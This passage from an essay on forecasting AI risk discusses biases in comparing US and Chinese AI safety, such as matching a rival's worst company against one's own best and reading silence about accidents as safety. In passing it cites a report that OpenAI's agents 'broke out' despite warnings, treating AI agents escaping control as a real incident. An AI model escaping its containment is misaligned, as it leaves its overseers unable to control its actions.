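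**Comparing a rival's worst with one's own best** makes the rival look too dangerous. In the Future of Life Institute's index, Anthropic scored 5.7 times as high as DeepSeek, but xAI scored only 1.4 times as high as DeepSeek. American incidents deserve the same attention as Chinese ones. For example, *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) describes warnings that OpenAI missed. An analyst who found the same facts about a Chinese company would probably blame censorship or fear of officials. Chinese state media make the same error in reverse when they compare American break-ins with the most helpful Chinese model. A forecaster can guard against this error by comparing each side's best company with the other's best, and worst with worst.

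**Treating a lack of reported accidents as evidence of safety** makes secretive states look safer than they are. In the updating table, a year without reported accidents would barely change the beliefs. The error is easy to spot when a forecaster can't name anyone who would have noticed an accident and been free to report it, and for a secret programme there may be no such person.

**Letting the desired policy set the estimate** can bias it in either direction, depending on which policy the forecaster wants. Flyvbjerg found this kind of bias in forecasts for new railways. On average, costs were 44.7 percent above the forecast and passenger numbers were 51.4 percent below it. Honest mistakes should average out near zero, but these errors consistently made projects look better than they were. He attributes them partly to optimism and partly to "strategic misrepresentation", in which planners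 deliberately distort the figures to win approval.

People who forecast China's handling of AI have similar incentives. An American company that wants fewer rules at home and a think tank that has long argued for export controls both benefit from a high estimate of the danger from China. A diplomat who hopes for an agreement with Beijing and a company that sells chips there benefit from a low one. The British Treasury responded to the bias in transport forecasts by telling planners to adjust their figures using data from past projects, and warned that future funding would depend on it. Governments could similarly ask analysts to write down R, w and their reasons before discussing policy, and then to apply the same method to their own country. An analyst who accepts coal mines as the reference class for Chinese AI but rejects Upper Big Branch as evidence about American AI probably settled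 on a conclusion before choosing the evidence.
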